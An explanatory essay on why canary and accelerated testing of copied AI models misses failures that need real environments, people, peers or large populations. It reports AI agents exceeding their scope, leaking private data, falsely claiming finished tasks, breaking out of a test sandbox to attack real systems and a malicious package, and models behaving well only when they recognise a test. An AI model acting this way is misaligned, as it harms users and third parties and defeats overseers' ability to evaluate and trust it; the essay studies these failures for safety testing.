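# Failures of copied AI minds that appear only with a real environment, real peers or a large population

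## Canary instances and accelerated running

A trained AI model is a file, and whoever holds it can run as many copies as their computers allow. A cautious developer may start a few copies and watch them for trouble before starting the rest. Software engineers release new programs in much the same way and call it canarying, after the caged birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. A developer could also run a copy faster than its normal rate, fitting months or years of its working life into a short test. Even a well-run test of this kind will miss some failures, because they arise only when copies meet the outside world, people, other agents, or one another in large numbers.

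### Templates and copies

The template is the trained model or digital mind from which all the copies come. In present AI systems, it is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that all the machines serving Claude load the same model file and run the same software, and that the file never changes once loaded (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2024). He could see no point at which the model might drift from the version Anthropic had launched.

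Copies of one template behave differently because users give them different inputs and each word is chosen partly at random. They share a disposition, meaning that any copy given the same input has the same probability of producing each possible response. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, compares the model's decisions to policies rather than individual choices, because so many people send it messages. On this view, some requests may deserve a refusal even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm.

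A fault in the template also works like a policy, because if a developer starts a thousand copies, all of them have it. A thousand human employees would each have a different set of weaknesses, and many of those weaknesses would not coincide.

Writers on digital minds reached the same point earlier through whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology in which a program reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do its owner's job. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls such programs ems and imagines employers training one for a job and copying it a million times. Each copy begins with exactly the original's memories and mental habits, and its experiences diverge from then on. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) assumes that copies also begin with the original's motives and loyalties. He imagines experimenters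 teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, testing the results, and building the template for the next generation from the best performers.

### Canarying in software

In 1913, the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed using canaries to detect toxic gas in mines, according to *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018). Canaries are smaller than people and breathe faster, so the gas overcomes them sooner.

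Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, defines canarying software as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, and evaluating it. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest, still running the old version, is the control. Suppose a new version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If engineers install it everywhere, one request in five fails. If they give it 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. This reduces the harm twentyfold but also makes the problem harder to detect, because a 1% error rate may look like ordinary background errors. Engineers therefore have to measure the two groups separately to see the canary's 20% failure rate against the control.

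A canary must be large enough and run long enough to represent the whole deployment, but a larger canary exposes more users to any faults, and a longer run delays the next release. A team that releases 20 times a day cannot watch each version for a week. The size and duration needed also depend on the metric, since engineers can see almost at once whether requests succeed but may need a longer run or a larger canary to learn anything from the length of a queue. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour will probably miss them. Where a single job takes hours, as in video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job.

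Google has automated much of this. Its analysis service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, each on as little as five minutes of data. Davidovič and Beyer explain that a pass means only that the service did not find the canary meaningfully worse than the control, not that either of them is healthy. This comparison is sensible for an update to a program that has run for years, but less useful for a new kind of template, which has no established control.

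A canary release depends on live traffic. Google warns that engineers will not find every defect in a release until it receives real traffic, however thorough the automated tests. Artificial requests can exercise most of a program's code, but they put it into far fewer states than real use does. On a billing system, they might also charge real customers. Engineers can instead copy live requests to a test system and discard its answers, which is called teeing. The inputs are realistic, but users never receive the answers and so can't respond to them.

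A canary instance of a digital mind is a copy run ahead of the rest so that its failures give warning before the others are exposed. An isolated canary has no contact with the real outside world, real users or other agents. This differs greatly from Google's practice, in which a software canary handles requests to the service it is about to join. Haldane's bird likewise breathed the air of the mine that the men were about to enter. An isolated canary doesn't meet the conditions that the other copies will face, so it can't warn of failures that only those conditions cause.

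### Why test a digital mind alone

The case for isolation is that a rollback cannot undo everything. Restoring the old version of a faulty web service stops the errors, but restoring the old version of a capable agent does not repair the damage if the agent has used network access to delete data, publish secrets or copy itself elsewhere. The speed of copying adds to the worry. Shulman (2012) argues in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that if computing power were abundant, emulations could multiply extremely rapidly, run faster than people and create more capable successors. It would then be reassuring to know that the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, loyal and humane.

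In the 2010 paper, Shulman lists exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the software as ways to examine an emulation. He notes that the results may not last, because copies may change their values as their experiences differ. He therefore proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one from the tested state, which works if the copies consent. Present AI systems come close to this when each new conversation starts from the same unchanging file. But the procedure certifies one state of one mind, in situations that the testers thought to stage, so it leaves open what many such minds would do together.

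In the world of Hanson's book, ems agree that others may sometimes place them in simulations they cannot tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation therefore suspects a simulation and behaves especially loyally. This is useful as long as the em cannot tell the two apart, but it also makes it hard for a tester to tell how much of an em's good conduct comes from the suspicion. Elsewhere in the book, Hanson describes a practice closer to a canary, in which ems learn what their own later lives will be like by watching older copies in the same jobs.

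Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a real test of this kind from early 2026. It had a 24-hour observation window, the calendar time for which testers watch a canary before deciding whether to go ahead. Anthropic kept the first deployable version of the model out of its internal agentic tools, which let a model act on a computer, and allowed only a small group to use it. Meanwhile, staff from several teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real coding prompts from inside the company. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model went into internal use on February 24.

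The window missed the behaviours that later concerned the company most. Anthropic's staff later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job and it stopped every similar job, including those of other users. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page. In its retrospective, the company gives several reasons for missing these behaviours. Its automated auditor had trouble simulating very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that testers needed a large number of transcripts to see one. Because few people were allowed to use the model, it was given fewer kinds of task than it would be in ordinary use. The short window also focused attention on the most blatant failures.

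This canary was only partly isolated, and Anthropic did not speed it up. Running it faster might have produced more and longer transcripts, but it would not have exposed the canary to a greater variety of colleagues. Comparison with an older model would not have revealed the added danger either. On tests of propensities and decision making alone, Anthropic found every version of Mythos Preview less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The added danger came from the model's greater capability and the new ways people used it.

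### What a faster clock finds

The speed-up factor, *s*, is an instance's running speed divided by its normal speed. Hanson's "kilo-em", which runs at 1,000 times human speed, has *s* = 1,000. In an observation window of *W* days, the canary runs through *sW* days of its own time, though not everything it experiences speeds up with its clock.

Accelerated running works best for finding failures that an internal counter triggers, such as one in the Boeing 787. In a directive in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that laboratory testing had found a fault in the aircraft's generator control units. Each unit contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four main units on a 787 were powered up at the same time, they would all enter that mode together 248 days later,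 and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight.

The directive does not give the counter's size, but the figure fits a common design. A counter that ticks 100 times a second and overflows at 2³¹ ticks will do so after 21,474,836 seconds, or 248.55 days. In general, if a counter gains *k* ticks per day of normal running and fails at *L* ticks, an ordinary instance fails after *T* = *L*/*k* days and an accelerated one after *T*/*s*. The test catches the fault if *T* ≤ *sW*. At *s* = 1,000, the 787's counter would overflow in just under six hours.

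Accelerated running helps only if the counter advances with the instance's own steps, because a counter that follows the calendar won't advance faster on a faster processor. The testers also must not restart the canary, because a restart sets the count back to zero. The FAA's stopgap relied on this reset by having airlines switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced that measure with a requirement to install new software.

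The 787 also shows how copying can make a fault of this sort worse. Testing one unit on a bench is enough to reveal the overflow, but the aircraft loses all power only because its four units are identical and someone started them together. Engineers who know both facts can predict that loss without building an aircraft.

A language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, works somewhat like a counter. Anthropic had scattered reports that early versions of Mythos Preview put seemingly excessive effort into documenting their state as they approached that limit. A faster instance fills its window sooner, so testers see the behaviour sooner. Running emulations faster could reveal the effects of ageing sooner too. Hanson expects an em to grow inflexible with experience and to lose its competitive edge within a few subjective centuries. A kilo-em, which runs at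 a thousand times human speed, experiences a century in about five weeks.

Hanson assumes that the hardware an em needs is roughly proportional to its speed, so an em at 1,000 times human speed needs about as much hardware as 1,000 ems at normal speed. A developer could instead use that hardware to run 1,000 copies at normal speed for a day and get the same number of computing steps. But each copy would run for only a day, too short a time to reveal a fault that takes 248 days to appear.

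### A million copies and one day of warning

Suppose a developer plans to make a million copies of one template, but first runs a single isolated canary at 1,000 times its normal speed and watches it for one day. The canary completes 1,000 days of running, or about two years and nine months. If the hardware needed is proportional to speed, the test takes a thousandth of what the million copies will need. It would expose the 787's fault on the first morning, along with any other fault that depends only on the instance's own steps and appears within 1,000 days. Hanson's ageing ems would still pass, since their problems start much later.

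The same test may miss five other kinds of failure:

- An event or condition in the real environment may trigger a fault, and the canary never meets it because nobody built it into the test.
- People may react to the system in ways that change what it does, by coming to rely on it, for instance, or by setting out to break it.
- Trouble may start between the copy and its peers, the other agents that act on their own goals in the same setting, whether or not they come from the same template.
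- Above a certain number of interacting copies, the group may behave in a way that no small group does, although no single copy has changed.
- A fault so rare that one instance is unlikely to meet it in 1,000 days may become almost certain once a million copies add up their exposures, the separate occasions on which it could strike.

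## Why speed multiplies only some kinds of experience

The one-day test at 1,000 times normal speed misses these failures because a faster clock speeds up only what the canary does itself. The argument has four steps:

1. A test shows a failure only if the conditions that trigger it occur during the observation window.
2. Running a canary faster multiplies only the exposures that its own computing produces.
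3. Physical processes, people, the calendar and other agents set the pace of some triggers.
4. So no speed-up, however large, reveals a failure that needs one of those triggers.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. None of the premises is quite true without qualification.

### Testing the premises

Software is good evidence that a test reveals a failure only when the failure's trigger occurs. Most programs do not wear out. *Achieving Product Reliability* (Doganaksoy, Meeker and Hahn, 2021) explains that their faults are usually there from the start and may stay hidden until someone enters a particular set of inputs or the system reaches a particular state, such as a heavy load of users. Hardware can behave the same way. In 2007 DaimlerChrysler recalled more than 270,000 minivans from parts of the United States that salt their roads heavily in winter,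 because salt tends to corrode the airbag sensors. A test car could have driven any distance on a dry, unsalted track without revealing the problem.

Testers can sometimes predict a failure they haven't seen, though. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a test of light-emitting diodes in which a diode counted as failed once its light fell to 60% of the starting level. None failed during the test, but the engineers had measured how fast each one was dimming, so they could extend the curves and estimate when it would fail. This works because a diode dims measurably before it fails. But an agent that misbehaves only when a customer threatens it may give no sign beforehand. The premise therefore limits what a test can show, although testers might still predict some failures by other means.

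If a canary is isolated, running it faster multiplies only the experience that its own computing produces. A faster canary with a network connection can also request more web pages per day, so some of its outside exposures increase too, until it spends most of its time waiting for replies.

Doganaksoy and colleagues list the units that engineers use for a product's lifetime, such as calendar time for mobile phones, miles for the moving parts of car engines, operating cycles for garage-door springs and start-ups for gas turbines. A faster processor adds computing steps but none of these, so outside triggers arrive no faster. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a friend drop a teacup. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. To the mind, the cup takes several hours to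 reach the carpet (75 minutes would be nearer for a one-metre fall), which leaves time to read a couple of papers. The cup still falls in about half a second of calendar time, and a one-day test can include only the cups dropped that day.

The third premise is least secure where it concerns other agents. If the peers are also programs, a tester can run them as fast as the canary, which speeds up their meetings too. But testers can do this only with agents they control, not with a competitor's agent or the person it works for. The surroundings might be sped up as well. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind might cope with a slow world partly by being virtual. A virtual world can keep up with any mind, but it contains only what its builders put into it, and whether they can put in enough is a separate question from speed.

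### Counting exposures

A simple model makes the argument exact. Let *e*ᵢ be the number of exposures of kind *i* during a test, and let λᵢ be the probability that one such exposure triggers the failure. If exposures act independently and each λᵢ is small, the canary gets through all of them with a probability of about exp(−Σ λᵢ*e*ᵢ), where the sum runs over every kind. The probability that the test shows at least one failure is therefore

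P = 1 − exp(−Σ λᵢ*e*ᵢ).

Statisticians already use this sort of model for AI. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how Zheng and colleagues planned tests of self-driving cars. They assumed that disengagements, in which a person takes over driving from the automated system, follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a given average rate. The chance of seeing none then falls exponentially with exposure.

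Suppose a customer service agent carries out 10,000 internal steps and receives 100 messages from real customers on an ordinary day. It has a fault that occurs once in a million internal steps. An isolated canary running at 1,000 times normal speed completes 10 million steps in a day, so λ*e* = 10 and the test has a 99.995% chance of revealing the fault.

Suppose the agent also has a fault that occurs once in a thousand customer messages, which makes it a thousand times more likely per exposure than the fault in the internal steps. The isolated canary receives no customer messages, so *e* = 0 and P = 1 − exp(0) = 0, even with a speed-up factor of a million. After release, a single copy receives 1,000 messages in ten days and has a 63% chance of failing in that time. A million copies would produce about 100,000 failures on the first day.

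The pass is no evidence against the customer fault, because the canary was certain to pass whether the fault occurred on one message in a thousand, on every second message or never. If the canary had received some real messages, a pass would have put an upper limit on λ.

Let *r*ᵢ be the number of exposures of kind *i* that an instance has on an ordinary day, and *W* the observation window in days. In the sum, the speed factor *s* multiplies only the exposures that come from the canary's own computing, for which *e*ᵢ = *sr*ᵢ*W*. Exposures from outside arrive at their own pace, so for them *e*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ*W* if the canary has contact with the outside, and zero if it doesn't.

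The model gives every exposure of a given kind the same chance of causing a failure. That is wrong for the Boeing 787's counter, which had no chance of failing for 248 days and then was certain to fail. The model also treats each kind of exposure separately, but some failures need two conditions at once, such as a heavy load while a customer is disputing a bill. A tester has to count these coincidences as a separate kind of exposure. That count is zero if either condition never occurs in the test, however often the other does.

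The formula is also hard to apply in practice because hardly anyone knows the λs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that records of AI failures rarely include the exposure, so developers cannot convert a count of incidents into a rate. They propose public registries that would list how many systems are in use and for how many task-hours or tool calls (a model's requests to use another program). Developers can already use the formula to see which exposures a test lacks, but until such figures exist they can seldom use it to calculate a trustworthy probability.

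### The cost of waiting

A developer might respond by connecting the canary to the outside world and running it fast anyway. How much time this saves depends on how much waiting the work involves. Let *p* be the share of elapsed time, at normal speed, that an instance spends waiting for something outside, such as a person's reply, a delivery or another company's server. Work that takes one day at normal speed takes *p* + (1 − *p*)/*s* days on the faster clock, because only the computing shrinks. This gives

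effective speed-up = 1/(*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*).

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up a program gets from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence. If an instance spends 5% of its time waiting and *s* is 1,000, the effective speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20. A year of experience then takes about 19 days, compared with about nine hours if the instance never had to wait.

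With *s* fixed at 1,000, small amounts of waiting make a large difference:

| Share of time spent waiting (*p*) | Effective speed-up | Time needed for a year of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 500 | 17.5 hours |
| 1% | 91 | 4 days |
| 5% | 20 | 19 days |
| 20% | 5 | 73 days |
| 50% | 2 | 183 days |

The effective speed-up cannot exceed 1/*p*, however fast the processor is. At *p* = 5% that limit is 20, and a canary at *s* = 1,000 nearly reaches it. The canary spends 98% of the test waiting, so paying for a faster processor would gain almost nothing.

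Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies similar reasoning to scientific research in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI systems that absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, and lists the speed of the outside world first among the things that would still limit them. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed. Building hardware and communicating with people take time, and even existing software can be slow to respond. Scientists also often need to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Amodei guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but he is very sceptical of fitting 100 years into one. His estimate is a speedup of about ten, which matches the formula's ceiling for work with a *p* of 10%, although it also allows for greater intelligence and for many projects running at once.

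Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these delays, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. This would help researchers a great deal but not testers, because a canary that avoids slow encounters with the outside world finishes its work sooner but gets less of the exposure the tester connected it for.

Running a canary much faster than its environment can also make its behaviour unrealistic. If a customer takes an hour to answer, a canary running at 1,000 times normal speed waits nearly six weeks of its own time. If it keeps thinking throughout, it may lose track of the conversation or give up on the customer, which an ordinary copy would have no reason to do. It may also use those weeks to work out a far better reply than an ordinary copy could. Testers can avoid this by pausing the canary until the answer arrives. Its behaviour is then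 realistic, but the test runs at the slow overall pace that the formula predicts.

### Accelerated life testing

Makers of physical products have dealt with this problem for decades. They often have only months to show that a product will last for years, so they run accelerated life tests, in which they use it more often than a customer would or subject it to more heat, voltage or other stress. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing machine bearing. Half of such bearings fail within 12 years at eight loads a week. Running 112 loads a week, 14 times the normal rate, fits the same number of loads into about ten months.

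The calculation assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly they come. Escobar and Meeker call this reciprocity and describe several cases where it does not hold. A toaster tested without time to cool between slices builds up more heat than it would in a kitchen. Some copier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Products can also deteriorate while idle, and a test that removes the idle time also removes that deterioration. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list neglect of idle time as a common mistake in accelerated testing.

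Computing satisfies reciprocity better than most machinery does. Given the same inputs, a program normally goes through the same steps at any clock speed, so engineers could speed up the 787's counter a thousandfold and still trust the result. That factor would be extraordinary in physical testing. Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who thought that acceleration factors of ten were not unreasonable but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". His warning is too strict for a counter, but it seems about right for a canary whose work depends on replies from people.

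The more serious problem is that acceleration may affect one cause of failure and leave another untouched. Suppose the washing machine also has a rubber seal that hardens with age and fails after five years, regardless of use. In the test at 112 loads a week, bearings start to fail within months, while the seals are still nearly new. The engineers study the bearings, predict a life of about 12 years and ship a machine that leaks after five. The seal's failure is a masked failure mode, because the faster mechanism ends the test before the slower one appears. In *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, Meeker and Escobar (1998) warn that extrapolating from test conditions to ordinary use is a serious concern. In a later review, they advise engineers to make sure that a test produces the same kind of failure as ordinary use does, and to expect different mechanisms to speed up by different amounts.

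*Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes how General Electric designed, tested and began producing a cheaper refrigerator compressor between 1983 and 1986. Engineers stopped the accelerated tests after a year without a single failure. By 1987 more than a million compressors were in service. The first one failed after a year and a half, and virtually all of them would eventually have failed early. Replacing every compressor that the company could find cost more than $450 million. The accelerated tests had not brought this failure forward far enough for anyone to see it before the company repeated the flaw in every compressor of that design.

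AT&T had a similar experience with a new lead-acid battery. Accelerated tests in the early 1970s had suggested it would last 70 years, but problems began in 1978, and the company had to replace a large proportion of the hundreds of thousands it had installed.

Some methods accelerate a test without running the system faster. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) proposes stressing an AI system with very noisy or deliberately misleading inputs, or with conditions unlike any in its training data. Pan and colleagues list these methods and a higher rate of use as the three ways to accelerate a test of AI. In the exposure formula, a stress test raises λᵢ or *e*ᵢ for a trigger that the tester has chosen, so it can expose faults that clock speed alone would never reach. This limits the argument but doesn't refute it, because the tester must first think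 of the trigger and be able to produce it.

Too much stress can also produce failures that would never happen in ordinary use. In the diode test, the highest combination of temperature and current caused a new kind of failure, and engineers who included those results got physically impossible estimates of ordinary lifetimes. Escobar and Meeker mention another case, in which a company spent heavily to fix a fault that only the test conditions could cause. A developer who trains a model to withstand bizarre prompts that no user would write may be making the same mistake.

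Meeker observes that engineers usually achieve less acceleration as they move from testing materials and components to testing whole systems. The same should be true of AI, because a model alone has almost nothing to wait for, but working with customers, suppliers and other companies' software adds many delays.

### Finding out which condition a failure needs

The argument so far separates failures that an isolated canary can show from those that it can't. To sort the latter into kinds, investigators can take a failure that has occurred among deployed copies, change one condition at a time while keeping the others as they were, and see whether the failure survives:

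- Replace the real environment with recorded data and imitation tools. If the failure disappears, it needs something in the real environment.
- Replace the people with scripts that send similar messages but never react to what the copies do. If the failure disappears, it needs people's reactions.
- Replace the peers with simple programs that give fixed responses. If the failure disappears, it needs other agents with goals of their own.
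- Divide the population into small groups that cannot reach one another. A million copies might become 1,000 groups of 1,000. The number of copies and the length of the run stay the same, so if the failure disappears, it needs a large interacting population.
- Keep the groups as large as before but stop the run sooner, which reduces the total exposure. If the failure becomes rarer in roughly the same proportion, it builds up with exposure.

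Dividing the population is the most useful of these changes because people easily confuse failures that need a large population with failures that only need many chances to occur. Both appear when a million copies start work and not when ten do. Dividing the copies into 1,000 separate groups will barely change how often a rare fault in single copies occurs, but it will change how often failures occur if they spread between copies or need a large population.

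Many failures depend on more than one condition. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to a wrong action, although no single component seems to have failed. The wrong action disappears if investigators replace either the technician with one who checks dates or the document store with an up-to-date one. Because the failure occurs only with both the real store and the real person, a canary that lacks either will not reveal it.

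Pan and colleagues also sort failures into four levels: technical components; the agent's loop of sensing, thinking and acting; its conduct; and the network of agents with its governance. This classification shows where something went wrong, which a repair team needs to know, but it is less useful for deciding whether a canary could have given warning. For example, an agent that chooses the wrong tool has failed in its loop, but that failure might appear in any test or only when a real tool responds in a way that the imitation doesn't.

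Removing one condition at a time can miss a cause when another condition is enough to provoke the same failure. Suppose that either an angry customer or a hostile peer is enough, and the deployed copies meet both. Investigators who remove only the customers still see the failure, as do those who remove only the peers, so they might wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. To avoid this mistake, they have to remove conditions in combination, and five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 combinations. A rare failure may also be absent from a run by chance, so investigators have to repeat the runs enough times to tell whether removing the conditions prevented it.

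### Running many canaries in parallel

If the outside world doesn't speed up, a developer could instead use one fast canary's hardware to run 1,000 canaries at normal speed, each dealing with a different part of the world.

Running many isolated canaries in parallel does not supply the missing exposures. If a thousand canaries each receive no customer messages, P stays at zero. Connecting them to real customers helps. If each canary received 100 messages in a day, the thousand would receive 100,000, and a fault that occurs once in a thousand messages would show up about 100 times. Parallel canaries are the right way to find faults that a single encounter can trigger, provided the developer is willing to expose that many people to an untested system.

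Adding customers or deployments can't replace elapsed time. A thousand customers who have each used the system for a day provide 1,000 customer-days, but none of them has relied on it for three years or forgotten how to do the work without it. The same limit applies whenever each step in a chain of events has to wait for the last. A fault that appears only at the twelfth monthly review of an account takes a year to appear, whether the developer runs one canary or a million. Amodei makes this point about research, writing that many lines of work can proceed side by side, but experiments have an unavoidable delay and scientists must repeat them a minimum number of times.

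The exposures may also not be fully independent. If a developer gives all 1,000 canaries the same 100 test cases, the canaries together meet only 100 different situations. Sharing a template makes their results even less independent. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so engineers could not calculate their combined reliability by multiplying their separate reliabilities. A thousand passes from copies of one template are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand passes from unrelated systems.

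Separate canaries also don't interact. If the developer lets them exchange messages, they become one another's peers and may reveal failures that no lone copy could. But a test with a thousand copies may still miss failures that appear only among a million.

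## Failures that need the real environment

A failure that needs the real environment does not appear in a simulation. This can happen because the simulation omits something that matters, because an action's consequences arrive only after the test is over, or because the mind behaves differently depending on whether it believes the setting is real.

### What a simulation leaves out

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents for two weeks with working tools and real people. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with files that persisted between conversations, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell for running commands. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, connected the models to these tools and by default prompted each agent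 every 30 minutes to check for anything that needed attention. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

They found at least ten significant security breaches. One case shows especially well what a simulation can leave out. A researcher gave an agent called Ash a fictional password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. The researcher approved, and Ash reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash had wiped only the email setup on its own machine, which also removed its access to email.

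A tester who built an imitation email account would probably give it a single store of messages and a working delete command. Ash would delete the message and pass the test. The real account had no delete command and kept a second copy of the message on a server. A tester who thought of these ordinary details could add both in an afternoon, but a real environment has thousands like them, and nobody knows which ones matter before the failure happens.

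Other agents gave away private information. One refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in an email, but handed over the whole email, including the number, when asked for it. Ash gave 124 email records to a researcher who was not its owner and who said that time was running out. Two agents instructed to answer each other did so for about an hour. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine showed otherwise, so a test that relied on the agents' own reports would have missed these failures.

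Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. Their setup let untrusted people message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against. Most of what the agents did began with a human request, so the study provides little evidence about what they would do if left alone. No one ran the same agents in a simulation for comparison. Even so, Ash's false report about the email seems to have needed a real environment, because it depended on a copy of the message that a simple imitation would not have had. This is less clear for the disclosures, which seem to depend more on a persuasive person than on a real mail server. A tester who had thought of the trick could probably reproduce them with a script.

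### Consequences that come back later

Even when a canary has contact with the outside world, an observation window that is too short will end before delayed consequences arrive, and running the canary faster doesn't make them arrive sooner. A one-day test would have missed what happened after Ash wiped its email setup. The next day, Ash posted about it on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A day later, acquaintances outside the laboratory told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

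Speeding up a canary can even remove a failure that an ordinary run would show. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a failure that could be missed this way. In an exercise, an internal research model had to break into a target machine and find hidden information. The machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model went looking for the machine, reached the public internet through a configuration error, and broke into a real company's system.

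The trouble began when a timer in the environment ran out. Suppose a canary had done the same work at 1,000 times normal speed, except for the 1% of the original time spent waiting, which could not be sped up. The effective speed-up would be about 91, so Anthropic's longest run in these incidents, which took 34 hours of active work, would have taken about 22 minutes. The target would still have been running at the end, and the canary would not have had to decide what to do without it.

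Testers can also be slow to notice a failure. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents on July 30, 2026. The search had missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A six-month observation window for the January test would have closed before anyone knew about the failure.

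### When a mind can recognise a test

A mind that can tell a test from ordinary use can behave well only when tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and current models have a good deal of it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. They report the results as an AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

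The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each company's closed family scored highest in that family, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, though Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Some of this may come from the choice of records. Every judge found records from Claude models more like real use than records from other models, and which model produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues correct for this. They measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would raise the question itself or act on the answer.

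A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts by reading the internal activity of each of six models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes from eight experiments on 37 open models that evaluation awareness is not a single capability. A low score on one measure of it therefore doesn't guarantee a low score on another. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always put it into words.

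Anthropic therefore also looks for it inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of a simulated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports that in the latest figures 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Such an estimate matters because the 43% would include transcripts in which the model behaved more cautiously because it suspected a test, as well as transcripts in which it took a risk because it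 thought nothing was at stake.

A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same sentence had barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but work on deception is consistent with them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning.

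Simple arithmetic shows why more testing doesn't cure this. Let *b* be the share of test runs that the mind takes for tests, *u* its rate of misconduct in those runs, and *v* its rate when it takes the setting for real. The tester measures

misconduct rate in the test = *bu* + (1 − *b*)*v*.

Suppose a mind never misbehaves when it suspects a test, misbehaves in 2% of tasks that it thinks are real, and recognises 90% of tests. The tester measures a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. After release, the mind takes almost every task for real, so the rate rises to nearly 2%. Running a thousand canaries, or one canary a thousand times faster, would only make the 0.2% estimate more precise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model remarked on being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

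### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

The same formula applies to a mind that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real. For such a mind *u* is larger than *v*, and the danger is that it will mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's four incidents are close to this case. They cover seven runs by four Claude models, all in security exercises from one outside partner. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a fictional scenario with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

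Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst, spending most of a long session trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. Once it succeeded, 15 outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of these companies' systems leaked its access details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

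Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic later showed each piece of that evidence on its own to separate instances of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. In one of those actions, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then talked itself into being fairly confident that it was in a simulation.

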